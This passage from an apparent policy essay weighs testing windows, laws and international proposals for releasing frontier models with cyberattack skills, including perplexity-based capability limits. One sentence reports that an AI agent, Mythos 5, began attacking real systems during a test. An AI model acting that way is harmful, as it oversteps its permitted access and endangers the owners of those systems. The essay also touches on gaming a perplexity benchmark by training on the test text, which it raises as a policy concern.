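The minimum period protects the testing of A's model but doesn't preserve the partners' head start, because attackers can already use D's model. It also keeps A's model from ordinary defenders for almost three more weeks. Combining it with the agreed response fixes most of that problem, because A would give the model to many more vetted defenders and still finish its tests before general release.

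Checkpoints and a clearinghouse do more for the partners' head start than a promise to wait longer after the rival's release, because work finished before the release still counts and the promise adds no finished work. In an example with invented numbers, the two rules together would leave the partners with 110 patched flaws and 30 open ones on day 10.

The case is harsher than the releases of 2026, since GLM-5.3 was close to the leading models at finding known flaws but well behind at exploiting them. If D's model had been like that, A could have kept its own model's exploit-writing skills restricted after day 10. An agreed response should therefore depend on which skills the rival has matched.

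Only the capability threshold could have affected D's own decision, and only with a law behind it or D's consent.

### Which laws would have reached D?

Existing rules differ a great deal in what they require before release.

| Rule | Who it covers | Before release | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Outside evaluation in many cases; 20 business days as an example of enough time | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act, which carries fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
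| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | A public report, which large developers must use to say how far outsiders took part in risk assessment | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
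| China's generative AI measures | Services for the public in mainland China | A security assessment and a filing, if the service can influence public opinion | Binding; regulators can order corrections or suspend a service |

The European code comes closest to setting a common minimum testing period, but it gives 20 business days only as an example. It also lets developers skip outside evaluators if their model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find qualified evaluators despite a proper search. Developers can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that they comply with the AI Act.

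The two state laws mainly require disclosure. A developer could comply with SB 53 by reporting accurately that no outsider had tested its model. This disclosure still has some value, because customers and journalists can ask why. The laws also require developers to report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, which helps with testing after release.

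China's rules can delay a launch until officials have accepted the filing, but officials focus much more on what a chatbot tells the public, including about politics, than on whether it can break into a network. The rules also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they are poorly suited to model weights that people download abroad.

None of these rules would have reliably stopped D on day 10. The AI Act can apply to open-weight models, and the European Commission could fine D afterwards if the model was on the EU market. But a fine wouldn't undo the release of the weights, and it might be hard to collect from a company with no European business. If D had less than $500 million in revenue, it would also be exempt from most of California's requirements.

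### Proposals from late 2026

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

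perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

Here N is the number of words in the text and p_i is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity is easy to measure, and one number would be easier to compare across companies than a long list of tests. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's skills without making it better at predicting text.

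GLM-5.3 supports Kaplan's objection, because a limit on the base model's perplexity would have missed the hacking skill that Z.ai added through post-training alone. A developer could also cheat by training on the test text, so an outside body would have to keep the text secret and run the test itself. Perplexity might be an early signal that a model needs closer study, but a threshold for hacking has to be based on direct tests of that skill.

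The competition problem is also more serious under OpenAI's proposal, because the laboratories would be agreeing on how capable their products may become. A government could reduce the legal risk by adopting the limits itself, but it would then have to decide what to do about companies that refuse to follow them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has more signatories but commits them to less. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts are the most useful part for testing windows. If an agent from one company starts attacking real systems during a test, as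 Mythos 5 did, other developers should hear about it before they run similar tests. But Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments didn't sign.

Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to bring in more countries through a "Manchester Compact". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach developers that the Paris Call doesn't. But it would need the consent of governments that disagree about who should test models. Two months earlier, the White House had asked American companies to keep new models from Britain's testers. An agreement on incident reports seems more likely than one on a minimum number of days for testing.

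The US-China talks matter most for a developer like D, because the leading closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. In September the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

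The two governments could realistically negotiate a promise of advance notice. Each could ask its developers to announce, say, two weeks ahead that they will publish the weights of a model above an agreed level of hacking skill. Z.ai did roughly this with GLM-5.3 on its own initiative. The notice wouldn't reveal how the model works or require either country to let the other test it. Compliance would be easy to verify because anyone can download the published weights, test them and check whether the notice came in time. A promise about models that stay on a company's own servers would be harder to verify.
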